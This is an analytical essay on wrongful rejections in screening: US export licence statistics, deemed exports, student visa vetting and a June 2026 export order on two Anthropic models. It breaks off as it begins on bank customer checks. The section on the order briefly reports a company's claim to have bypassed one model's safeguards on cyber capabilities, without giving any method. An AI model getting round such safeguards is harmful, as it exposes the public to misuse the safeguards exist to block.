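The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* records 580 denials among 37,943 export licence applications, or 1.5%. That low rate alone doesn't show that few were lost, because the bureau (BIS) also returned 4,998 applications without deciding them, and some exporters and universities never applied, like the laboratories that stayed off the select agent register.

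### How an application is decided

A licensing officer at BIS first checks that the form is complete and gives a valid name and address for each company and person on it. The officer then confirms the item's classification on the control list, considers whether the stated use is normal for such an item, and checks the buyer against the government's lists of restricted parties. Enforcement officials may add a recommendation, and a senior officer reviews the result. *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), from the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, describes these steps.

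The departments of Defense, Energy and State can each recommend approving, denying or returning the application. If they disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee, which reviewed 614 cases in fiscal 2023. Only 45 of those went on to a more senior committee. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that officials at these departments have sometimes recommended denial because a formal dispute gets them information they can't get from BIS's computer systems. Honest exporters then wait longer because the agencies share information poorly.

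BIS can approve an application, deny it or return it without action. A denial forbids the export, while an approval gives the exporter a licence, usually valid for four years and often with conditions attached. BIS returns an application without action when the file has a serious gap that BIS cannot fix, such as a missing document or a question the exporter did not answer in time. It may also return one because the exporter asks for it back or does not need a licence. A returned application may therefore mean a lost sale, a few weeks' delay or no loss at all, and the published totals do not separate these outcomes.

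### What the figures show

The table gives the results for recent years. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the bureau's reports for 2020 and 2021.

| Year | Applications processed | Approved | Returned | Denied | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2020 | 37,895 | 86.3% | 12.5% | 1.2% | 23 days |
| Fiscal 2021 | 41,446 | 86.0% | 12.3% | 1.7% | 26 days |
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 85% | 13% | 2% | 38 days |
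| Calendar 2025 | about 30,500 | – | – | – | 62 days |

The outcomes of licence applications barely changed between 2020 and 2023, and in 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned almost nine applications for each one it denied. The average processing time has nearly tripled since 2020, to 62 days. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* describes this as expeditious, since the law allows 90 days, and notes that a 43-day government shutdown slowed the work. Its main text does not break down the outcomes, so we can't tell whether refusals rose as well.

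The average also leaves out applications that are still waiting. Suppose BIS decides 900 applications in 60 days each and leaves 100 others undecided for a year. Its average for the year is 60 days, but once it decides the other 100, the average for all 1,000 rises to about 90. An agency that holds its hardest cases will look faster than it is. This may have happened in 2025, when BIS processed about 20% fewer applications than in fiscal 2023. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng 2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 31 companies by the US-China Business Council, which represents American firms that trade with China. About two thirds of the companies had licences pending for at least three months, and 31% had licences pending for one to two years.

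The results also vary by destination. This table uses the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Analysis of U.S. Trade with India, 2022* and official testimony about China that Shepardson reported for Reuters.

| Destination, 2022 | Approved | Denied or returned | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 87.3% | 12.7% | about 40 days |
| India | 83.8% | 16.2% | 37 days |
| China (fiscal year) | 69.9% | 30.1% | 77 days |

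BIS denied only four of the 1,226 applications for India, or 0.3%, but returned about 195. About one in six applications therefore ended without a licence, at least on that attempt.

A second official testified that about 26% of applications for China were denied or returned in 2022, a somewhat lower figure that Shepardson also reported. Whether returned applications are counted makes a much bigger difference. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the approval rate for China from 2018 to 2022 was about 93% when returned applications were excluded and 73% when they were included. Members of Congress who thought BIS was too lenient had been citing only denials.

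The buyer's country seems to matter more than how dangerous the goods are. In fiscal 2023, BIS denied only 0.3% of applications to export a group of military items, mostly aircraft parts and electronics, whose main buyers included Japan, Canada and Britain. It denied 2.1% of all other applications, many of them for goods with ordinary commercial uses.

The higher rate for China does not by itself show that more applications are wrongly rejected. The Chinese government works to remove barriers between civilian and military research, so an honest civilian buyer may be unable to promise where a machine or its design will end up. But some of the rules go well beyond sensitive goods. The Entity List names foreign organisations that generally cannot receive American items without a licence. *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS),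 shows that the approved licence applications for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, included exercise equipment and office furniture. Sichuan University is also on the list, but BIS judges each application for it separately, and has approved components for treating tumours and hepatitis at the university's hospital. For most listed organisations the policy is to presume denial, and a hospital under that policy might well not have received those components.

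From 2018 to 2023, BIS denied, revoked or returned 33% of the 3,934 applications involving Chinese organisations on the list. These made up 62% of the total value, so larger deals failed more often. In the last nine months of 2025, BIS granted only 16 new licences for listed companies, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration, whose approach it now calls "rubber-stamping". The buyers can hardly have changed that much in so short a time, so most of the fall must come from a stricter threshold and from exporters who saw no point in applying.

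### Britain and the European Union

Britain publishes more about how quickly it processes licences than the United States does. In the first quarter of 2026, ECJU, the British licensing unit, closed 66% of applications for standard individual licences within 20 working days and 92% within 60 working days (12 weeks). These figures are for applications handled in LITE, its new computer system. Processing was slower the year before, and the UK government says the move to LITE caused short-term difficulties. The share of cases closed by a deadline is more useful to an applicant than an average, because it gives some idea of the risk of a very long wait.

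The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024* counts 15,464 applications processed that year, but the licensing statistics record only 11,415 decisions. Formal refusals cannot explain the gap of about 4,000, roughly a quarter of the applications. Presumably these ended in other ways, with some exporters withdrawing and others learning that they needed no licence.

According to the European Commission, national authorities in the European Union reported 487 denials of dual-use exports in 2024, and exporters used 18,549 individual licences. If nearly all the denials concerned individual licences, the refusal rate was about 2.6%, close to the American rate. Countries with different procedures have similarly low refusal rates, probably because exporters everywhere avoid applying when they expect a refusal.

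### Deemed exports

A deemed export licence lets a foreign national inside the United States work with controlled technology or source code. Whether someone needs one depends on their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so two engineers working from the same drawing may need different permissions.

These licences are a small part of the total. BIS received 1,457 such applications in 2022, including some for foreign nationals in third countries. From 2018 to 2022 it processed 509 applications for Indian nationals, of which it approved 438 (86%), returned 70 (14%) and denied one. With a denial rate of 0.2%, the system looks very generous.

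However, very few foreign workers go through deemed export licensing. *Export Controls*, an older GAO report, found that the United States issued about 1.05 million visas from fiscal 2004 to 2009 to people from 13 countries of concern for specialist jobs in high-technology fields. In the same years, the Commerce Department issued deemed export licences covering about 3,200 people from these countries, or roughly one person for every 330 visas.

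Most of the others probably needed no licence because their work involved nothing on the control list. Some employers may have broken the law without knowing it, which was GAO's concern. Other employers would have known the rule and kept their foreign staff away from controlled projects. The wrongful rejections are in this third group, where an engineer whom BIS would have cleared never gets to work on the project. The licensing data do not distinguish this group from the other two.

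Universities have a way around much of this. The rules exempt fundamental research, meaning work whose results the researchers intend to publish, so most laboratories can admit students of any nationality. The difficulty comes at the edges, for example when a company pays for a project and wants to keep part of it secret. Official guidance does not address the issues most relevant to universities, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2020). A compliance office that cannot tell whether a project is exempt can apply for a licence and wait, or it can ask the professor to choose an American student. The second is quicker and leaves no file. Nobody seems to have counted how often it happens, although more than 2 million foreign students and scholars were at US universities in 2019, as GAO noted in a later report. (Many of the same people face a separate check when they apply for a visa.)

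The government has accepted that deemed export licensing can drive people away. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, but did not require licences for Chinese nationals who worked with the technology in the United States. BIS officials told the Inspector General that the benefit of foreign talent outweighed the risk that some of these workers would pass on secrets. When BIS asked for public comments a year later, most commenters supported the exemption and warned that a licence requirement would interfere with recruitment, force companies to remove experienced employees and disrupt their planning.

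The Inspector General objected that BIS was relying on companies' own precautions without any programme to check them, but did not dispute the exemption itself. The criticism seems fair, and BIS could address it by inspecting the companies' controls, without making each foreign engineer wait for a licence.

### The applications nobody makes

CSET argues that firms apply for an export licence only when they expect to get it, because applying is slow and expensive. BIS similarly says that exporters dealing with organisations on the Entity List mostly submit applications that are likely to succeed, because it publishes its policy for each organisation.

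This can make the refusal rate almost meaningless as a measure of loss. Suppose 100 exporters each want to make a harmless sale. Thirty do not apply because the buyer will not wait. Of the 70 who apply, BIS approves 60, returns nine and denies one. The refusal rate is 1.4%, but 40 of the 100 have no licence. If the waiting time doubles and 20 more exporters give up, the refusal rate could barely change.

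The number who give up is unknown, but two surveys show that some do. Between January and March 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, collected 31 substantive responses from technology exporters. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported an average within the legal limit. Just over half had lost business because of delays. Several had stopped pursuing certain opportunities, and a fifth were reorganising their business to avoid some categories of controlled goods. Respondents also complained of particularly long delays for deemed exports.

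In Zheng's survey, 35% of the companies that answered a question about procedure (probably seven of 20) complained of delays to deemed export licences. Companies also described rejections they thought unjustified and trouble recruiting foreign nationals and staffing research projects.

Both surveys reached companies with a reason to complain. CSIS sent its questionnaire through trade associations and acknowledges that firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. About two thirds of its respondents were in the semiconductor industry, where the controls are tightest, so their waits are a poor guide to how long an ordinary exporter waits. The surveys are good evidence that slow licensing makes some firms give up, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many do.

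The CSIS survey is also weak evidence about small firms, because 94% of the companies in it had more than 500 employees, and the same proportion had staff who worked full time on export compliance. Small exporters probably do worse. Some respondents had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out what was happening to their applications. A company with ten employees and one foreign order may have to choose between paying a lawyer and dropping the order.

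Waiting times for friendly countries have grown too. Licences for chips going to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, according to industry data cited by Transport Topics. That is about as long as BIS took to process applications for China in fiscal 2022. The buyer's country can hardly justify such a long delay, which suggests that part of the problem is that BIS works slowly.

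### The case that few refusals mean few losses

A more favourable reading of these figures is that nearly all US exports leave without a licensing officer reviewing them. In fiscal 2023, exports under a BIS licence were worth $8.5 billion, or 0.4% of all US exports. Another 0.9% left under standing exceptions that need no individual licence. Of the exporters who applied that year, 85% got a licence, and the average wait was under six weeks.

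Clear rules should also produce a low refusal rate. If BIS announces that it will not license a certain machine for a certain buyer, sensible exporters will not apply, and some of the sales they drop are ones the controls exist to prevent. The State Department official who reported three denials of arms exports to South Korea said the low number "stands out", according to Export Compliance Daily.

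The favourable reading of low refusal rates is probably right for most trade with allies when the licensing office works quickly. A five-week wait is a nuisance, but a 300-day wait amounts to a refusal for a buyer who needs the part this quarter. The favourable reading also assumes that exporters who did not apply were right not to. If an honest hospital and a front company are on the same list, clear rules keep both out.

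Official audits do not settle the matter either. The Inspector General's staff examined 76 of the 17,801 applications for China that BIS approved over five years, and found none approved against the rules. They did not take a similar sample of the denied and returned applications. Reviewing 76 of those, with the same access to the files, would give a first estimate of how many were wrongly denied or returned.

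### The June 2026 order

On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two newly released Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was built on Mythos 5, with safeguards to block public access to its strongest cyber capabilities. Axios' *Scoop* reported that a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence to supply either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign person in the United States, with financial penalties for violations. The order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

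The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By the end of that night, Anthropic had switched off both models for all customers, Americans included, because it saw no other way to comply. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Limited access to the new models returned on 26 June, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

An administration official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. The government had first asked Anthropic, unsuccessfully, to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. This was a reason to delay access for everyone, but not to treat an American stranger as safer than a British one.

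Anthropic said the letter "did not provide specific details" of the concern. It believed the weakness was narrow, and that the same method would draw similar capabilities from other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. It argued that no developer could release anything new if the government withdrew every model with a flaw of this size. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set by law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

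Outside commentators were mostly critical of the order. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called it "cartoonish" and could not tell whether its purpose was to punish Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that it would push many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home. But the security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising its models as dangerous.

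The summary of *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026), by a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, describes the controls as "unprecedented". They differed from ordinary deemed export rules in at least two ways. The ordinary rules cover the release of technology and source code, but someone who queries a hosted model receives an answer and never sees the code, so it is at least arguable whether that counts as an export. Ordinary controls also usually depend on the person's country, while this order treated a Canadian and an Iranian alike. President Trump's executive order on testing new models, signed earlier that month, gave no authority for a compulsory licence, because it was voluntary and expressly avoided a licensing system.

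### A rule the screener could not apply

An ordinary deemed export rule can work because it applies to employers. An American company has to see papers showing that a new employee may work in the country within days of their starting, so it can find out who is a foreign national. Anthropic could presumably have done this for its own staff, but not for its customers. It had hundreds of millions of them by its own account, and most had signed up with little more than an email address and a means of payment.

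A screener that has to apply a criterion it cannot check can at first only admit everyone or reject everyone. Anthropic, which faced penalties for admitting a foreigner and none for rejecting an American, rejected everyone. The order did not exclude Americans, but they all lost access, so the false rejection rate among them was 100% for those two weeks.

Checking each customer would have taken time and produced errors of its own. At $2 a check, 200 million customers would cost $400 million. An American driving licence does not prove citizenship, because foreign residents can hold one, and many Americans have no passport. If "foreign person" had its usual meaning in export law, permanent residents would have been exempt, but even a passport would not have shown that they were. Eligible people with the wrong documents would then have been wrongly rejected. Later that month, the administration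 used a list of approved customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A list avoids this problem because a developer can look up a name, but it leaves out anyone nobody thought to include.

The episode was short, though, and in some ways unusual. The administration had wanted Anthropic to pause the release, so the shutdown may have suited it, and an order written to preserve Americans' access might have allowed time for checks. Anthropic may also have chosen the most cautious reading of the letter. It probably knew enough about some large corporate customers to keep serving them if it had had more time to work out how. The harm to most users was modest, because they still had Opus 4.8 and other companies' models. A nationality rule with several months' notice, applied to a few thousand organisations that a developer had already checked, could wrongly reject far fewer Americans, though it would still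 shut out harmless foreigners.

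## Is nationality a fair sign of risk? Visa vetting of students and scientists

The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models treated all foreign countries alike. Visa officers distinguish between countries, and sometimes between universities, so their decisions should help show whether nationality is good evidence of danger. However, American officers usually refuse students because they doubt that the student will go home after the course, and the high refusal rates in the news come mostly from these cases. Officers much less often refuse students because they might take sensitive technology with them, and only these refusals resemble the vetting of dual-use capabilities.

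### Will the student go home?

American consulates refused 35% of applications for the F-1, the main student visa, in 2025, up from 23% in 2015. These figures come from *Beyond the Interview* (2026) by Shorelight, which recruits international students and so has an interest in more approvals, but it got its data from the State Department. ICEF Monitor's *Visa rejections climb in the US for international students from key markets* gives the rates by region: 9% for Europe, 41% for Asia and 64% for Africa. Ghana's rate was 81%, and BUILA's *US visa refusals hit decade high* reports a rate of 91% for Somalia.

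US law requires these applicants to show that they do not intend to immigrate. Officers look for reasons they would return home, such as a job, property or family, and a 21-year-old from a poor country may have few of these. Refusal rates for visitor visas show a similar spread across countries. In fiscal 2025 the United States refused 58% of visitor visa applicants from Uganda and 2% of those from the United Arab Emirates, according to the US State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate*. Worries about technology can hardly explain this gap, because tourists don't come to train in laboratories.

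Britain refused only 4.1% of study visa applications in 2025, though that was its highest rate since 2016, according to Times Higher Education's *International master’s students on the up but visa refusals rise* (2026). The table compares the two countries.

| Applicants from | Refused by the US, 2025 | Refused by the UK, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 61% | 3% |
| Nepal | 81% | 7% |
| Pakistan | 71% | 11% |
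| Bangladesh | 73% | 14% |

The United States refused Indian students about 20 times as often as Britain did. The two countries also differed in which nationality they refused most often. A nationality's refusal rate therefore reflects the screener's test at least as much as it reflects the applicants.

The British figure leaves out anyone a university declines to sponsor, so it doesn't prove that Britain makes fewer mistakes. A student needs a university's sponsorship to apply for a visa, and a university can lose its licence to recruit abroad if the Home Office refuses too many of the students it sponsors. Universities therefore have good reason to turn away anyone who looks doubtful. This is another case of institutional vouching, with the same incentive to be cautious that American laboratories had.

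Neither country's figures give a false rejection rate, because nobody can observe whether a refused student would have followed the rules and left on time. An officer who judges each Nepali student on evidence that few Nepali students can provide will refuse most of them, even if officers review every application case by case, as the State Department told reporters they do.

Refusal counts also leave out people who never apply. The number of student visas that the United States issued to Indians fell by 56.6% in 2025 (Alexander, 2026, *International enrollment in American higher ed declined in 2025*). The refusal rate for Indians rose from 53% to 61%, which on its own would have cut the number of visas by about 17%. If both sets of figures cover the same period, applications must have fallen by nearly half, so most of the missing students were never refused because they did not apply.

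### Travel bans

Some applicants cannot pass vetting, whatever evidence they bring. As of September 2026, a US travel ban fully or partly restricted entry for people from 39 countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*. Nigeria, which had 21,850 students in the United States in 2024/25, is one of them. President Trump's reasons included visa overstays, governments that refuse to take back deported citizens, and countries with "deficient" vetting of their own. A country's poor vetting leaves US officials with little information about any applicant from there, but it is not evidence that those applicants are dangerous.

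In August 2026 a federal judge struck down a separate freeze on immigrant visas for 75 countries, partly because it discriminated by nationality. The ruling did not affect the travel ban, and Cubans still could not get student visas in November (Fonseca, 2026, *US Visa Curbs on Cubans Remain in Force*).

A ban can raise or lower the refusal rate. Bans probably raised the rate for Africa in 2025, because officers had to refuse people who had already applied. Once students from a banned country stop applying, the rate may fall even though those students are now completely excluded.

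### Checks for sensitive technology

The United States has long had a separate check, Visas Mantis, to stop foreign visitors from acquiring sensitive technology. A consular officer who is concerned about an applicant's field sends the case to Washington for a security review. GAO randomly sampled cases from April to June 2003 involving science students and scholars and found that the check took 67 days on average, long enough for a student to miss the start of a term. The State Department had no data on how long these applicants waited for a visa overall.

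GAO recommended changes, the department drew up a plan in May 2004, and by that November the average wait was about 15 days, according to GAO's *Border Security* (2005). The quick improvement suggests that much of the earlier delay came from how the agencies handled files. The burden fell mainly on a few nationalities. Government Executive's *Student visitor screening process improvements cut clearance time* (2005) reports that 71% of the requests came from American posts in China, Russia and Ukraine.

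In May 2020 President Trump went further with **Proclamation 10043**, which barred Chinese graduate students and researchers who had studied at, worked for, done research for or taken money from an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of using civilian technology to strengthen the armed forces. The proclamation exempts undergraduates and people in fields that would not help that policy. It does not name the organisations or the fields.

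In *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) estimated that the proclamation would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, though they had low confidence in this range. They assumed that it mainly covered 11 civilian universities on the US Entity List, including the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which China's industry ministry supervises. About 2,850 graduates of the 11 went straight on to study in the United States in 2019, probably three quarters of them for a master's degree. The estimate also allowed for people with other links, such as a past job at a listed company.

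American officials put the effect at about 1% of the roughly 370,000 Chinese students in the country. But undergraduates are exempt, and the proclamation probably affects only science and technology courses. About 19,000 new Chinese graduate students start those courses each year, and the same estimate comes to between 16% and 27% of that group.

According to Law and Border, an immigration lawyer's site, the State Department had revoked about 1,000 existing visas by autumn 2020 and refused 1,964 applications under the proclamation in fiscal 2021, but later statistics obscure the number. The count of refusals is lower than Zwetsloot and colleagues' estimate partly because they included people who would not bother to apply, who they thought might be the majority.

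Some of the reported refusals are hard to defend on security grounds. The PIE News describes a doctoral student who visited family in China and could not get a visa to return. The refusal disrupted her work, but she continued her course remotely. *Students hit out at US visa refusals*, in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, quotes an applicant who said that another student had lost a visa for attending a high school affiliated with one of the Seven Sons. The account is second-hand, and the newspaper has an interest in making the policy look foolish, but the proclamation's wording is loose enough to allow such a decision.

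President Biden kept the proclamation. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* (2021, updated August 2024) notes that a few of the university's graduate students had reported refusals, while many others from China still got visas. Other American restrictions have since spread beyond universities with military ties. In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's leading civilian universities, to its research blacklist (Frontado, 2026, *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China’s top civilian universities*). If visa officers also treated ties to such universities as grounds for refusal, the proclamation would block far more people than was estimated in 2021.

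**The Academic Technology Approval Scheme.** Britain checks people individually. Since 2007, most foreigners who want to do postgraduate work in certain sensitive subjects have needed a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can apply for a visa. The scheme (ATAS) at first covered only knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction. It now also covers knowledge useful for advanced conventional weapons, and applies to research staff as well as students. The government gave the early figures in the table in a freedom-of-information case before the First-tier Tribunal, and the rest come from the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026).

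| Year and group | Approved | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9,548 | 69 | 0.7% |
| 2009 | 9,862 | 94 | 0.9% |
| 2025, students | 23,999 | 997 | 4.0% |
| 2025, researchers | 4,371 | 346 | 7.3% |
| 2025, all | 28,370 | 1,343 | 4.5% |

The refusal rate is now about six times what it was in 2008. The wider scope, stricter officials and a different mix of applicants could each have contributed. Researchers are refused nearly twice as often as students, which fits the view of some China specialists that experienced scientists carry a greater risk of technology transfer.

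As with export licences, the decisions do not cover every application. A minister told Parliament in January 2026 that ATAS had received about 35,000 applications the previous year, some 5,000 more than it decided. Some of those 5,000 were presumably still waiting, and others were incomplete or abandoned.

The government does not publish refusals by nationality. In an answer on the website Parallel Parliament, it explained that ATAS is "country-agnostic". That description is hard to accept, because people from the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and Japan don't need a certificate. An official told the tribunal that, for everyone else, the Foreign Office weighs a "technology risk", which depends on the course, and a "background risk", which depends partly on nationality.

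A London law centre had asked for the breakdown so that people could see whether the scheme discriminated. The government replied that the figures would reveal which countries it suspected, and the tribunal agreed. That argument has some force for the 193 refusals made up to March 2010, because a single refusal for a small country could point to one programme or even one person. With more than 1,300 refusals a year, the government could publish rates for large regions and reveal much less.

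### Iranians in the Netherlands and Norway

Dutch courts have ruled against a ban based on nationality. In 2006 the UN Security Council asked states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranians that could help Iran's nuclear programme. In response, the Dutch government barred Iranian nationals from certain nuclear sites and university courses unless it exempted them. A court in The Hague held in 2010 that this was unlawful discrimination, and the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed the result in 2012. The judges accepted that the state could keep nuclear knowledge from a weapons programme, but found that it had not justified treating all Iranians as a risk.

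The Dutch had reason to worry about foreign scientists. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, took designs for uranium centrifuges that later helped Pakistan build a nuclear bomb. A rule against Iranians would not have kept him out, and governments tend to choose which nationalities to list in response to the last known threat.

Norway decided cases individually, but its decisions still led to a dispute over nationality. In 2014 it refused or withdrew residence permits for some Iranian students and researchers, several of them at the technical university in Trondheim, after the security police warned that their knowledge could help Iran's weapons programmes. One was a doctoral student working on cleaner metal production. Several challenged the decisions, saying their research had no military use. The authorities' concern was not absurd, since materials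 science can have both civilian and military uses. But if an official knows only that someone is Iranian and studies metals, deciding case by case is little different from banning Iranians who study metals.

The Security Council's request lapsed under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, but in August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism for restoring the old sanctions.

### The case for counting nationality and university

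The best argument for these rules is that an honest student can become a risk after arriving if their government pressures them, and no interview beforehand would reveal this. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and a student with parents in China may find it hard to refuse. Supporters can make this argument without believing that most Chinese or Iranian students are spies.

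There are also real cases. Ji Chaoqun came from China on a student visa to study electrical engineering in Chicago. In 2023 an American court sentenced him to eight years in prison for working as a Chinese agent. He had collected background information on engineers and scientists whom Chinese intelligence might recruit. In 2020 prosecutors charged a former researcher at Boston University with hiding on her visa application that she was a lieutenant in the Chinese army.

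Where an applicant studied is more specific evidence of risk than their nationality. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that many graduates of the Seven Sons later work for state defence companies or the armed forces. The Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank, found hundreds of scientists at British universities who had ties to military-linked Chinese universities and were working on subjects relevant to weapons of mass destruction, though it did not accuse them of wrongdoing. A past university is also hard to hide because applicants need their degree certificate to get a place, whereas a state can coach them to give the right answers in an interview.

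But a whole university is a crude category. The Seven Sons are among China's elite universities, and Zwetsloot and colleagues found no evidence on how much their students consider military work when they enrol. Sichuan University, on the same list of 11, had 15,257 graduates in 2019 and runs a hospital. The list also misses military work done in some laboratories at unlisted universities.

### How much does the trait add?

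Documented cases show that the danger exists, but not how much a trait such as nationality raises the chance of it. That depends on how many people with the trait are harmless, and court cases don't record that number. The following example uses invented numbers because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose 20,000 people from one country apply for sensitive graduate courses, and 2,000 of them went to universities with military links. Suppose also that 20 of the applicants would pass on something harmful, 10 from the military-linked universities and 10 from other universities. Applicants from the military-linked universities are then nine times as likely as the others to pass on something harmful (1 in 200 compared with 1 in 1,800).

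The government could bar the whole nationality or only graduates of the military-linked universities. It could instead check each person's research plan, funding, past jobs and military service. Suppose this check catches 12 of the 20 malign applicants and wrongly rejects 2% of the legitimate ones. Finally, it could make the check stricter for those graduates (catching 8 of 10 malign applicants and wrongly rejecting 5% of legitimate ones) and lighter for everyone else (catching 5 of 10 and wrongly rejecting 1%).

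| Rule | Malign applicants stopped | Legitimate applicants rejected | Wrongful rejections per malign applicant stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar the nationality | 20 | 19,980 | 999 |
| Bar military-linked universities | 10 | 1,990 | 199 |
| Same individual check for all | 12 | 400 | 33 |
| Stricter check for some | 13 | 280 | 22 |

In this example, having attended a military-linked university is strong evidence of risk, yet 99.5% of the graduates of these universities who apply are harmless. Barring them all stops fewer malign applicants than checking people individually, and rejects five times as many legitimate ones. The best results come from using the university to decide how closely to check an applicant, and individual evidence to decide whether to reject them. This still treats applicants unequally, since legitimate graduates of military-linked universities are five times as likely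 to be rejected as other legitimate applicants. But 95% of them are accepted, while a blanket ban would reject them all.

After officers do the stricter check, the university is a much weaker sign of risk. Of the 2,000 graduates, 1,892 pass, and two of those are malign. That is about 1 in 950, close to the average for all 20,000 applicants before any check.

Suppose a place is worth $500,000 to a legitimate student and those who rely on their work. Under the decision rule from the earlier section, barring every graduate of the military-linked universities then makes sense only if each malign graduate would cause more than about $100 million of harm. The threshold is about $470 million for barring those who have passed the stricter check, and about $500 million for barring the whole nationality without checking anyone. Some knowledge, such as how to enrich uranium, could enable that much harm,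 but most of what a master's student learns could not.

These conclusions depend on the individual check working. If malign applicants were so well prepared that it missed 18 of the 20, it would wrongly reject 200 people for each one it stopped, the same ratio as the bar on universities. Supporters of Proclamation 10043 could reasonably say that this failure rate is more realistic for people whom a government has deliberately sent. But such a government could also adapt by sending only graduates of universities the bar doesn't cover, and the bar would then reject 2,000 harmless people and stop nobody.

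A useful test of any rule based on nationality or university is whether it would still improve the decision after a proper assessment of the individual. The governments concerned have not published evidence on this. They could have reviewers assess a sample of past applicants' files with the nationality and university removed, then count how many decisions change when the reviewers learn them. This would show how much weight officials give to these traits, but not whether the traits deserve that weight.

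### Effects on research, and where people went

Delay causes the best-documented harm to research. The Russell Group, which represents leading British universities, surveyed 1,450 students and staff and found that ATAS checks on students took 53 working days on average, against an official limit of 30 (Times Higher Education, *PhD students ‘shunning UK over tardy security checks’*, 2023). The government now says it processes 98% of applications within 30 working days. With 35,000 applications a year, that would still leave about 700 people waiting longer.

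People can lose a place during such waits, because grants and courses have fixed dates. In a January 2026 debate in Parliament, which Westminster Brief's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* reproduces, the MP Wendy Chamberlain said that a tenth of the ATAS students at the University of St Andrews had their start dates affected. Other universities had told the Russell Group that students and researchers had withdrawn and gone to other countries, and that large companies had left joint projects because they couldn't wait. Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers* (2026) describes a Syrian academic already working at St Andrews who missed his father's funeral while waiting for a visa renewal that needed a new check, which he passed.

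There is little direct evidence of where refused people go. After the United States announced a freeze on visas for Nigerians in December 2025, Nigerian students' searches for American courses on one company's websites fell by more than half, according to ICEF Monitor. Interest shifted to France (up 40%), Italy (33%), Australia (21%) and China (17%). Searches don't show where students eventually enroll, but a measure justified by American security shifted some of this interest to China.

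The same concern applies to Chinese scientists. WUTC (2025) reports a CSET finding that about 90% of the Chinese students who came to the United States for science and technology degrees between 2000 and 2015 stayed to work there. At that rate, turning away 100 legitimate students means losing about 90 future scientists and engineers, many of whom will presumably work in China instead. A high stay rate also means that fewer students take their knowledge home, although those who stay can still send secrets abroad. More recent students may be less likely to stay.

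### Access to AI by country

Visa refusal rates and the travel ban mostly reflect doubts about whether a visitor will leave, so an AI developer that wants to judge risk by country should not start from them. Overstaying is irrelevant when a bank's security team in Lagos uses a model from its own office, and Nigeria's place on the travel ban list is not evidence of whether the team would misuse the model.

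The argument about state pressure carries over, but it applies more to where an organisation operates than to its staff's passports. A government can order a company on its territory to hand over its account. Iran's government has less power over an Iranian engineer at a Toronto hospital, although it may still be able to threaten the engineer's relatives in Iran. Anthropic's published criteria include the legal environment in which an organisation operates, so they fit this argument better than the June 2026 order did.

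A developer that hosts its model also has an advantage over a visa officer, because it can grant access in stages. The officer has to make the whole decision at the start since, as the British minister told Parliament, nobody can recover sensitive knowledge once someone has shared it. The developer can give an applicant from a higher-risk country limited access, watch how they use it for a few months and then decide whether to allow more. The record of use is evidence about the individual that no consulate has, and an applicant with little documented history can build one without a famous university or a recognised certificate. The record is weaker evidence for identifying a patient attacker, who may behave well until they get more access. Staged access also can't help with models that people download.

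Without that kind of record, a developer knows less about its applicants than ATAS officials, who at least see a research plan. It will be tempted to judge applicants by their country instead. If it does, outsiders won't see the effect unless it publishes how many applicants from each region it accepts and rejects. For regions with hundreds of applicants, these figures seem unlikely to reveal whom the developer suspects, though it might object that they would, as the British government did.

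## What happens when only wrong admissions are punished? Bank customer checks

Banks already judge customers partly by country, as international rules require. Regulators have fined banks billions of dollars for serving criminals or breaking sanctions, but a bank that refuses an honest customer usually pays nothing. Banks therefore provide the best evidence of how screeners behave when they are punished only for wrong admissions.

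### How a bank checks a customer

The rules come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Nearly every country has adopted them.

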